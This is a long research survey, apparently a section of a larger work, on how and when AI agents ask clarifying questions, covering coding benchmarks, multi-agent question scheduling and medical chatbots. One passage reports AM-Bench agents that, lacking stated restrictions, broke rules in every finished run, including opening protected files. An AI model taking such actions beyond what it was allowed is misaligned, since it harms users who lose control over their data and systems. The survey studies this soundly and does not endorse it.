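Simulated users can make an agent look worse than it does with real people, as well as better. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent that had failed every time on the hardest shopping tasks with simulated users succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. Some of this is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by five simulated runs each. If the agent failed all five runs of a task partly through bad luck, it would tend to do better on that task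 in any new test. The choice of simulated user also mattered. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 in that role raised the same agent's success rate from 67% to 76%.

A simulated user may also know more than the person it represents. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real replies to a chatbot with simulated ones. After the chatbot challenged something the user had said, real users pushed back 24% of the time when the chatbot was wrong and 19% when it was right. For one GPT-based simulated user, the figures were 49% and 21%. This simulated user sometimes disputed the claim it was supposed to be defending. In a test, such a user will correct some of the agent's mistakes using knowledge that a real user may not have. Two Claude-based simulated users reacted to disagreement more like real users, but they pushed back too often overall.

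These differences matter for results about asking because a question's value depends on what the user would have said without being asked. For example, REVOIR asked fewer questions on the cooking tasks, but that result came from simulated users, and the reduction might be larger or smaller with people who give partial answers. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents' ranking holds.

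## Coding agents given incomplete instructions

The planning agents in Ask2Decide knew that an operator had facts they lacked. A coding agent usually has to notice from the request alone that something is missing. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) describes a vague request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. CodeLlama 70B assumed ascending order and wrote the code.

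### Removing details from real bug reports

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether agents notice missing information in larger jobs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests, known as issues, from 12 Python projects. Reviewers had checked that each issue contained enough information to solve it. The researchers then had GPT-4o shorten each issue, keeping its technical terms but dropping most of the detail, such as code snippets and error messages.

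GPT-4o also played the user. It had the full issue and the names of the files to change. If the agent asked about anything else, it said "I don't have that information." The agents worked under three conditions: the short issue without questions, the short issue with an instruction to ask questions, and the full issue. Software tests then checked whether the agents' code solved the problem.

### Do agents notice the gap?

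In a separate experiment, each agent received either the full or the short issue without being told which. A neutral instruction said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that asking was critical to success. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

| | Short issue, didn't ask (neutral) | Full issue, asked anyway (neutral) | Short issue, didn't ask (strong) | Full issue, asked anyway (strong) |
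|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Under the strong instruction, Llama asked about nearly every issue, complete or not, so its low rate of missed questions doesn't mean it noticed gaps. Only Sonnet 4, when encouraged to ask, missed fewer necessary questions and also asked fewer unnecessary ones.

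Real vague issues may be harder to recognize than the short ones Vijayvargiya and colleagues used. They found that the real ones had more code snippets and error messages, which could make an issue look complete. But they counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later was recorded as not asking.

Newer models notice some gaps in instructions much better than others. Vaughan (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap*, summarizes a test in which the best models always caught missing numerical precision. Most never caught missing rules about ordering, and none caught more than 12.5% of missing rules for comparing values. The programming language supplies a default for comparing "Smith" with "smith", so the agent may never realize that it has made a choice.

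### How much an answer restores

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, DeepSeek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 54%. These figures don't measure how much of the lost performance the answers restored. For example, an agent might solve 50% of issues when given the full text, 30% when given a short version, and 40% when given the short version and answers to its questions. It would then reach 80% of its full-issue success rate but recover only half of what it lost.

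Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they obtained similar amounts of information. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that a user wouldn't know. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched for them anyway.

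### A separate agent to look for gaps

An agent busy fixing code may not check whether it understood the request, so Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, divided the work between two agents. The main agent explores and edits the code, while an intent agent reads the record of that work and looks for missing information. If it finds a gap, the system asks a simulated user about it. They tested this on shortened SWE-bench Verified issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

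| Condition | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Short issue, no questions | 54.8% |
| Short issue, one agent told at every turn to check for gaps | 61.2% |
| Short issue, separate intent agent | 69.4% |
| Short issue, one agent told that it is incomplete and that it must ask first | 70.4% |
| Full issue | 70.8% |

The intent agent recovered nearly all of the loss. But a single agent did just as well when it knew that information was missing, so the second agent seems to help mainly with noticing the gap.

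Vaughan (2026), in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, reports that the two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of the issues, averaging three per issue. On the other 156 issues, it solved 120 and the agent that couldn't ask solved 121, so it lost almost nothing by not asking. On the 344 issues where it did ask, these figures imply a success rate of 66%, compared with 44% for the agent that couldn't ask. The system was therefore good at identifying which gaps mattered. However, every issue was missing some detail, so these figures don't show how often the system would ask unnecessary questions when a user's request was complete.

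With another model, Kimi K2.6, the two-agent system asked questions about 87% of the issues, nearly nine for each, and also solved 69.4% of all the issues.

A single agent can also judge the request separately, as in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. The agent rates how much the request leaves open on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask the user.

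Noticing gaps is still difficult. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, including agents that use Edwards and Schuster's approach. The paper's method generates many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. On agents using models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with up to five questions per task, it identified the necessary questions more accurately than three other methods.

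### What a late answer is worth

Edwards and Schuster's single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, whereas the two-agent system asked most of its questions early or in the middle. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much such delays matter. They removed a goal (what to produce), an input (where the data is) or a constraint (a rule to follow) from each task. The agents couldn't ask questions, but the researchers sent them the missing information after a chosen percentage of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions.

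The table shows the share of tasks an agent solved at least once in three tries. The tool tasks were short jobs of 6 to 20 actions, such as finding and exporting data.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, tool tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, coding | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
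| Input, coding | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, coding | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On the tool tasks, an answer about the goal helped a lot when it came 10% of the way through, but hardly at all by halfway. According to the abstract, any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking, but the coding results contradict this, since all three kinds of answer still helped even at 90%.

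Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple limit. If C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depended on the missing information, then:

value of an answer at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

This assumes that an agent can't undo what it has done. Agents can usually rewrite code, which may be why late answers kept more of their value in the coding tasks. But some of those tasks took only one action with full instructions, so the answer arrived at the same moment in all five timing conditions. This makes delays look less harmful than they are. The samples were also small, with 18 to 31 model-task pairs in each row.

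Even when a late answer lets the agents complete the task, they have wasted work. In one of Gulati and colleagues' examples, a user wants data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The agents assume JSON, a format mainly for programs, but the user wants CSV, a plain table. If the job takes ten actions and only the first, finding the data, is the same for both formats, an answer that comes after all ten means nine were wasted.

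| When the agent learns the format | Actions wasted | Total actions |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 action | 0 | 10 |
| After 5 actions | 4 | 14 |
| After 9 actions | 8 | 18 |

If the agent asks only after sending the file to a customer, the customer also has to deal with the wrong file. In the coding tasks, agents wasted an average of 0.7 actions when the answer came 10% of the way through and 10.4 when it came 90% of the way through.

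Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions on their own initiative during office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT and halfway through for Claude. The instructions had warned the models that critical information might be missing, so GPT and Claude would probably ask less often without a warning.

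### How often agents ask in late 2026

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families on 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. How often an agent asks therefore depends on its harness as well as its model.

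Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how answers would have changed the results, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under full instructions. The last two columns count only runs that finished the task and broke no restrictions.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Broke no restrictions | Both | Both, if questions had been answered |
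|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as the data source | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished the task as often as they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. The test design partly explains this, since an agent can't be expected to follow a rule it has never seen. But the forbidden actions included opening protected files, and a cautious agent might have asked before doing that.

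In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analyzed almost 18,000 real coding sessions recorded up to September 2026, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users corrected them, rejected their work or reported failures in 45.7% of turns, though many of these complaints may have been unrelated to missing information.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that Claude asked more questions on difficult work. On the most complex goals, Cosmic reports, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. But Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague request. More often, it stopped to offer a choice of approaches. If the same proportion held for the most complex goals, Claude would stop to clarify a vague request in only about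 2% of turns.

### Assuming and reporting the assumption

Instead of asking, an agent can choose the most likely interpretation, do the work and report what it assumed. The developer can then review the code and ask for changes. Seeing a draft may also help developers decide what they want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions, which found that developers rarely specified tasks in advance and refined their requests as they went.

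The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, note that it may already be in a project's tests or issue history. The benchmark scores are consistent with this. Vaughan reports that vague wording cut success from 89% to 9% on ClarEval's short, self-contained problems. With a whole project to search, Edwards and Schuster's agent solved 54.8% of the short issues without asking, compared with 70.8% of the full ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests removed information in different ways and models may have seen some of the SWE-bench issues in training.

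Let p be the probability that the assumption is right, r the cost of reading the report, and d the chance that the developer notices a wrong assumption. Correcting a mistake costs c if the developer notices it and L if nobody does. The expected cost of assuming and reporting is then:

r + (1 − p) × [d × c + (1 − d) × L]

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a list should be in ascending order. Asking the developer would take five minutes of their time, and reading a report of the agent's assumption would take half a minute. The developer would notice 90% of wrong assumptions with a report and 50% without one. Reversing the order takes two minutes, but an unnoticed mistake would take an hour to track down later. Another agent is also 80% sure, but its assumption is that it may permanently delete some old records, which would take ten hours to recreate.

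| Expected minutes lost | Sort order | Deleting records |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 5 | 5 |
| Assume and report | 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60) = 2.1 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 600 = 120.5 |
| Assume silently | 0.2 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 60) = 6.2 | 0.2 × 600 = 120 |

The agent should assume a sort order and report it, but ask before deleting the records. Skipping that question would make sense only if the agent were more than 99% sure about the records. If the answer is probably in the project and easy to find, searching first is better than assuming or asking.

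Reporting works only if the developer reads the report. In the sorting example, asking is better than reporting if the developer notices fewer than about 65% of the wrong assumptions. Developers may often notice fewer than that, because in 41% of the SWE-chat sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept more of the agent's code in these sessions, which could mean the code was better or the developers checked it less carefully.

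The SWE-bench experiments can't show how well reporting works, because software tests graded the code and no developer read a report or requested a change. A wrong assumption therefore looks as harmful as possible in these experiments, even if a developer could have fixed it in two minutes.

An agent can't report an assumption it doesn't know it is making. If it never considers that a file might be off limits, it won't ask about the file or mention it in its report. A fixed rule to get permission before deleting data or opening protected files would prevent some of these mistakes, because the agent only has to recognize the action, not the gap in its instructions.

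## Several agents that share one person's attention

A developer with one coding agent can answer its questions as they come up, but several agents may need answers at once. Wang and colleagues give an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One agent, working on a daily sales report, needs to know which time zone to use for the start and end of each day. Another is building a checkout and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have stopped work until the same person answers. Dong and colleagues' method would compare each question's benefit with the effort of answering it, but would not account for how long the other agent has to wait.

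### Searching, working and asking

Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem. In their main example, a manager has several agents that each handle one purchase. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders.

In each time period, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't need the missing fact, such as calculating what each supplier would charge. It can also send the manager a question and keep working or searching while the question is pending. The manager is available in each period with probability h and answers at most one question per period. An agent finishes a task when it has done the work and has the fact.

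A central program makes all the decisions. It tries to minimize the expected total of four costs:

- **Delay (w).** Each unfinished task adds w per period, and urgent tasks have a higher w.
- **Search (c).** Each search uses computing time.
- **Interruption.** Each question disturbs the manager when it arrives, even if the agent later withdraws it.
- **Answering (r).** Each reply takes some of the manager's time.

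Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records, and a the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = p a (1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p (1 − a)^k)

The denominator is the probability that the first k searches all fail, either because the answer isn't in the records or because the agent missed it every time. The numerator is the probability that the answer is there and the agent misses it k times, then finds it on the next search. If p = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success, the second has a 0.21 chance if the first fails, and the third has a 0.14 chance if the first two fail. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the answer was never in the records.

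Suppose an agent has finished its other work and sent its question, but the manager is busy. Another search is worthwhile if:

q(k) × (r + w/h) > c

A successful search saves the manager a reply and saves the agent an average wait of 1/h periods. If w = r = 1, h = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a success saves 3, so the agent should keep searching while q(k) is above 0.033. With the probabilities above, it should give up after five failures.

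An agent that hasn't asked yet should also stop searching and ask after a certain number of failures, which depends on how disruptive a question is. With the same values, it should ask immediately if the interruption penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the penalty is 3, and after three if it is 8.

### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with plenty of other work can have more reason to interrupt the manager than an agent with less. The table gives the expected costs when w, r and the interruption cost are all 1, c = 0.1, h = 0.5 and p = 0.5, and a single search shows whether the answer is in the records.

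| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask, then only wait or work | Ask, search if the manager is busy, withdraw the question if the search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 4.00 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 4.00 | 3.55 |
| Chance that the manager has to answer | 50% | 100% | 75% |

An agent with no other work is finished if its search finds the answer. If an agent still has prices to calculate, searching uses up a period it needs for the calculations. It should ask the manager at once instead, because the answer can arrive while it is calculating.

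Asking early is better here only because the agent can withdraw its question. If it couldn't, searching first would keep the total burden lowest, and the manager would have to answer half the time. Allowing withdrawal reduces the total burden but raises the manager's chance of having to answer to 75%.

The saving in this example is tiny and disappears if an interruption costs more than 1.1. But the pattern is common. When Wang and colleagues let agents search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried. Withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting, by an average of 1.9% to 6.6%, and in 19% to 40% of settings the manager also gave more answers. They conclude that designers shouldn't judge an agent by how rarely it asks.

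### Whose question comes first

The simplest way to manage a queue of questions is to give each one a score based on its own task, such as its urgency, and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal with an example in which three agents have no other work and the manager is always available. Agent A's task has a delay penalty of 4 per period and a 75% chance that the answer is in the records. The figures are 1 and 10% for B, and 0.5 and zero for C, so only the manager can help C.

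| Expected total cost | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B are waiting | 6.10 | 6.14 | – |
| A, B and C are waiting | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

With only two agents, the manager should answer A, the more urgent, while B searches. B's search will probably fail, but B will then wait only briefly for the manager's next answer, which does little harm. Once C joins, answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. The manager should then answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C.

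Nothing about A or B changed, so no score based on each task alone could give both orders. But in 3,942 random groups of three tasks, adding the third reversed the order of the other two in only 2.0% and changed the best decision in only 0.8%. Using a good score of this kind to choose a question would therefore usually give the right one.

### A price for each pair of agents

With more than a few agents, calculating the best plan takes too long, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues' shortcut, the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP), solves only problems with one or two agents:

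1. It calculates the lowest expected cost for each agent if that agent had the manager to itself.
2. It does the same for every pair of agents sharing the manager. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's price.
3. It estimates the cost of any situation by adding up the single-agent costs and the prices of all the pairs.
4. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. The plan covers which question to send, which one the manager should answer, and which agents search or work.

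Suppose the manager is available half the time, and two agents can't work until the manager answers their questions. Each period of waiting loses 4 units of value for one agent and 1 for the other. The manager should first answer the agent that loses more, so the other waits an extra two periods on average, which loses 2 units.

PCP is optimal when no more than two facts are still missing. If all the remaining answers must come from the manager, PCP's cost is at most twice the lowest possible. If searches can still succeed, there is no general guarantee. Wang and colleagues provide a bound for individual cases, but checking it takes about as much computation as finding the best plan.

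Prices for pairs of agents also don't always reflect a queue that forms only in a larger group. If ten agents each have three periods of work left and the manager is always available, any two of them can get answers in time, so every price is zero. But the manager can't answer all ten in three periods. PCP therefore has the manager answer a question now whenever answering and waiting look equally good.

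### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues tested PCP on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, small enough that they could calculate the lowest possible cost for each group. They compared PCP with three simple rules and with a planner that treated each agent as if no other agent needed the manager's attention.

| | Average excess over the lowest possible cost | Largest excess | PCP's average saving |
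|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Planner that ignores sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |

The savings of 18% to 31% are relative to rules that never compare searching with asking. PCP beat the planner that ignores sharing, which does make this comparison, by only 1.1%. With three or four agents, most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing well between searching and asking for each agent. The order of the questions also matters, since the two "always ask" rules differ only in that order and the one with random order had nearly twice the excess cost.

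Coordination matters more in larger groups. In separate simulations, PCP's average saving over the planner that ignores sharing rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. That planner tends to have agents ask too much and search too little, because it doesn't count the benefit to other agents when one finds an answer itself.

### A test with language-model agents

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchases in groups of four. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver by an unstated deadline. It first picked out the current quotes from a list that also included old quotes and drafts, then calculated the total prices. A search returned six documents. If the search succeeded, one document contained the approved deadline and the other five were decoys, such as a supplier's recommendation or an earlier version of the requirement. A script played the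 manager.

The table gives the average cost over ten groups in each setting.

| Manager available | Cost of a search | PCP | Planner that ignores sharing | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

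PCP had a clear advantage over the planner that ignores sharing only when the manager was scarce and searching had a high cost. A first search had a 24% chance of success. For an agent with no other work left, success would avoid a reply, which costs 0.5, and an average wait of four periods, which cost 1 each. The search is worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than its cost of 1.5, so an agent considered alone shouldn't search. But if another agent is also waiting for the manager, success saves that agent four periods of waiting too. The search is now worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, more than its cost, so the agent should search.

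In this setting, PCP's saving averaged 11.2% per group, but it varied too much between groups for ten groups to establish it. The mathematical model's prediction of 9.4%, from 5,000 simulated groups, is better evidence. The agents made no mistakes, recognizing all 91 successful searches and rejecting all 276 sets of documents without the approved deadline, so the experiment followed the mathematical model exactly. It shows that a language model can carry out such a plan with clearly labelled documents, but it did not test the plan in an office with messy ones.

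### Wrong answers and wrong estimates

In the model, every answer from the records or the manager is correct. Real records go out of date, as they did in Ask2Decide. Suppose one in ten answers found in the records is wrong, the agent can't tell which, and a purchase based on a wrong answer loses 20. A successful search, which saved 3 in the earlier example, would now save 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 1 on average, so the agent should give up after three failed searches instead of five.

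The model's agents also never act on a guess. A coding agent that can assume a sort order and report the assumption doesn't need to join the queue, so the model probably overestimates how many questions a person has to answer.

PCP needs to know p, a and h in advance. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong values in 144 of the four-task cases, its average excess cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, though the worst case reached 10.3%. When PCP underestimated the manager's availability by 0.2, it overestimated the congestion and did worse than the planner that ignores sharing, whose average excess was 0.53%. These tests changed one value at a time, by the same amount for every task. In practice, a program's estimates might be too optimistic for one agent's records and too pessimistic for another's, which could put the questions in the wrong order.

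A central program also needs information on how urgent each task is and how far each agent has got. That is feasible if all the agents run in one tool, but less so if they come from several companies. The person also has to follow the order the program sets instead of answering whichever message arrived last.

Each agent in the model has exactly one gap and knows about it, but Edwards and Schuster's coding agents asked several questions per issue, and many agents don't notice their gaps. The model also treats each gap as separate, although one answer about time zones might help three agents on the same project.

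### People with many agents

Most people don't yet have this problem. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed Codex use in a week of June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had five or more at some point. Most of these heavy users are probably still closer to the four-task simulations than to the 48-task ones. The study counted agents running at the same time but not the questions they asked.

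Anthropic's staff may show what heavier use of agents is like. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked, and calls human attention the bottleneck. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), whose title quotes an employee, reports that agents spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents, for example by building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%.

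Waiting isn't necessarily a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the 80% measures how long agents wait but not w, the harm done by each period of delay. That harm is very small if nobody needs the idle agent's task until Friday.

The study suggests that a person's availability depends on how many agents they run. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In the model, h is the same with 48 agents as with four. If people spend more time reviewing work as they add agents, they will have less time for questions, and the queue will grow faster than the model predicts.

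The person's answers may also get worse. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally fried from supervising several fast-moving agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers approve coding agents' actions, hypothesizes that they check requests less closely as the number in a session grows. If this is right, an unnecessary question makes the answers other agents receive less reliable as well as later, so PCP underestimates the harm of asking.

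Some people already have relevant experience from managing others. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for coordinating and monitoring several coding agents, and six participants compared the work to managing people. Researchers among them chose an agent by its "background" and skills, such as whether it had the relevant specification files, much as they would choose a research assistant. An agent that already has the right files should need to ask fewer questions.

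People also tend to be available in stretches. Someone may check on their agents, answer five questions in a row and then go to a meeting, whereas in the model, the manager is equally likely to be free in every period. Wang and colleagues note that agents should therefore have questions ready when a stretch begins. One stretch is easy to predict, because a person who has just assigned a task is still there. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope then, before starting work. Nobody has yet measured how many later interruptions this would prevent, and it can't help with gaps that an agent discovers only while working.

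## Patients who describe symptoms to a chatbot

In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent asks the manager for the one fact it needs, so the manager never has to work out what to share. A patient who tells a chatbot about a bad headache may not have that help. They know when the headache started and whether their neck is stiff, but may not realize that these details matter. The chatbot has the medical knowledge to identify the relevant details, but its only information about the patient is what they type. It should therefore ask for those details, just as an AI with a repair manual should ask a technician for the error code.

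In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK could identify medical conditions with or without a language model. When the models were given a full patient description, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, and did worse than people who used a search engine or another method of their choice.

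### Ten scenarios and three models

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, including details unrelated to the illness, so participants had to decide what was worth mentioning. They then chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they based that choice on.

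The three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers, with at most two from any one person. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions.

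| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| The participant chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

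The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts the control group's rate at about 48% at most. The groups did about equally well at choosing what action to take. Across all groups, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, against 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

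The 95% figure favors the models. The question asked for all relevant conditions and did not penalize wrong suggestions, so longer lists had more chances of a match. Participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The models' own choice of action was right just 56% of the time, so even a perfect exchange of information would have left many people with the wrong advice.

### Symptoms that never reached the model

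A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, about 26 percentage points less often than when the models were given the full scenario. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of scenario and model. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or on their own initiative, but the other nine never did. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

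One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked for these details, which might have pointed to gallstones. The researchers recorded whether users gave enough information, but not how often the models asked for what was missing, so we can't use their counts to divide the blame between users and models. Still, the model was in a better position to prevent this failure, because it had the information that the location of a pain matters, which the user may have lacked.

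Two people given the same scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It sent one of them to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one of the two users mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The other had read the same fact and left it out. Bean and colleagues present this pair as an example of how inconsistently models respond to similar messages, but the missing detail was an important difference. If the model had asked both users how the headache began, it would have had the same information in both conversations.

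Some users made it harder for the model to get more information. Several asked mostly narrow questions. For example, asking whether stress could be the cause invites an answer about stress. One user seems to have deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it later.

The models also made mistakes with facts they had. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on one unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another model gave a participant in a British study part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. It apparently had no information about the user's country and guessed.

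### Correct suggestions that users did not take up

The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Relevant conditions came up in 69% of conversations but in fewer than 35% of final answers, so about half were left out.

The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants then named, 39% were correct, compared with the 34% expected from picking at random among the models' suggestions. Participants could therefore barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones, which is unsurprising because they had turned to a chatbot for knowledge they lacked. In Chu and Shen's terms, selection failed when participants described their symptoms, and utilization failed when they read the replies.

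Better questions alone might therefore achieve little. Suppose a chatbot asked for everything it needed and mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation. If users still took up only half of these suggestions, about 50% of their answers would be right, hardly more than in the control group. The benefit might be larger, because a chatbot with all the facts could rule out more wrong conditions and leave the user with an easier choice.

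Choosing the right action also matters more to a patient than naming the condition. Someone who forgets the term "subarachnoid hemorrhage" but goes straight to hospital has made the right decision. The chatbots did less badly on this measure, but they didn't help, since their users chose the right action about as often as the control group.

### A system built to ask

A chatbot can answer a question about symptoms without asking any of its own, but Microsoft designed its MAI-DxO system to keep investigating before it commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the system's latest results in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical exam. It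 then uses that information to choose tests, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe an earlier version in which one language model played a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis kept a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updated their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picked up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
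- Dr. Challenger argued against the leading diagnosis and looked for evidence that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship looked for cheaper ways to get the same information, such as asking the patient.
- Dr. Checklist checked the panel's work for errors.

The panel then agreed on whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. Like Dong and colleagues' clarify-or-commit agent, it weighed what it might learn against a cost, in this case the estimated price in dollars. Unlike that agent, it used a confidence threshold to decide when to stop.

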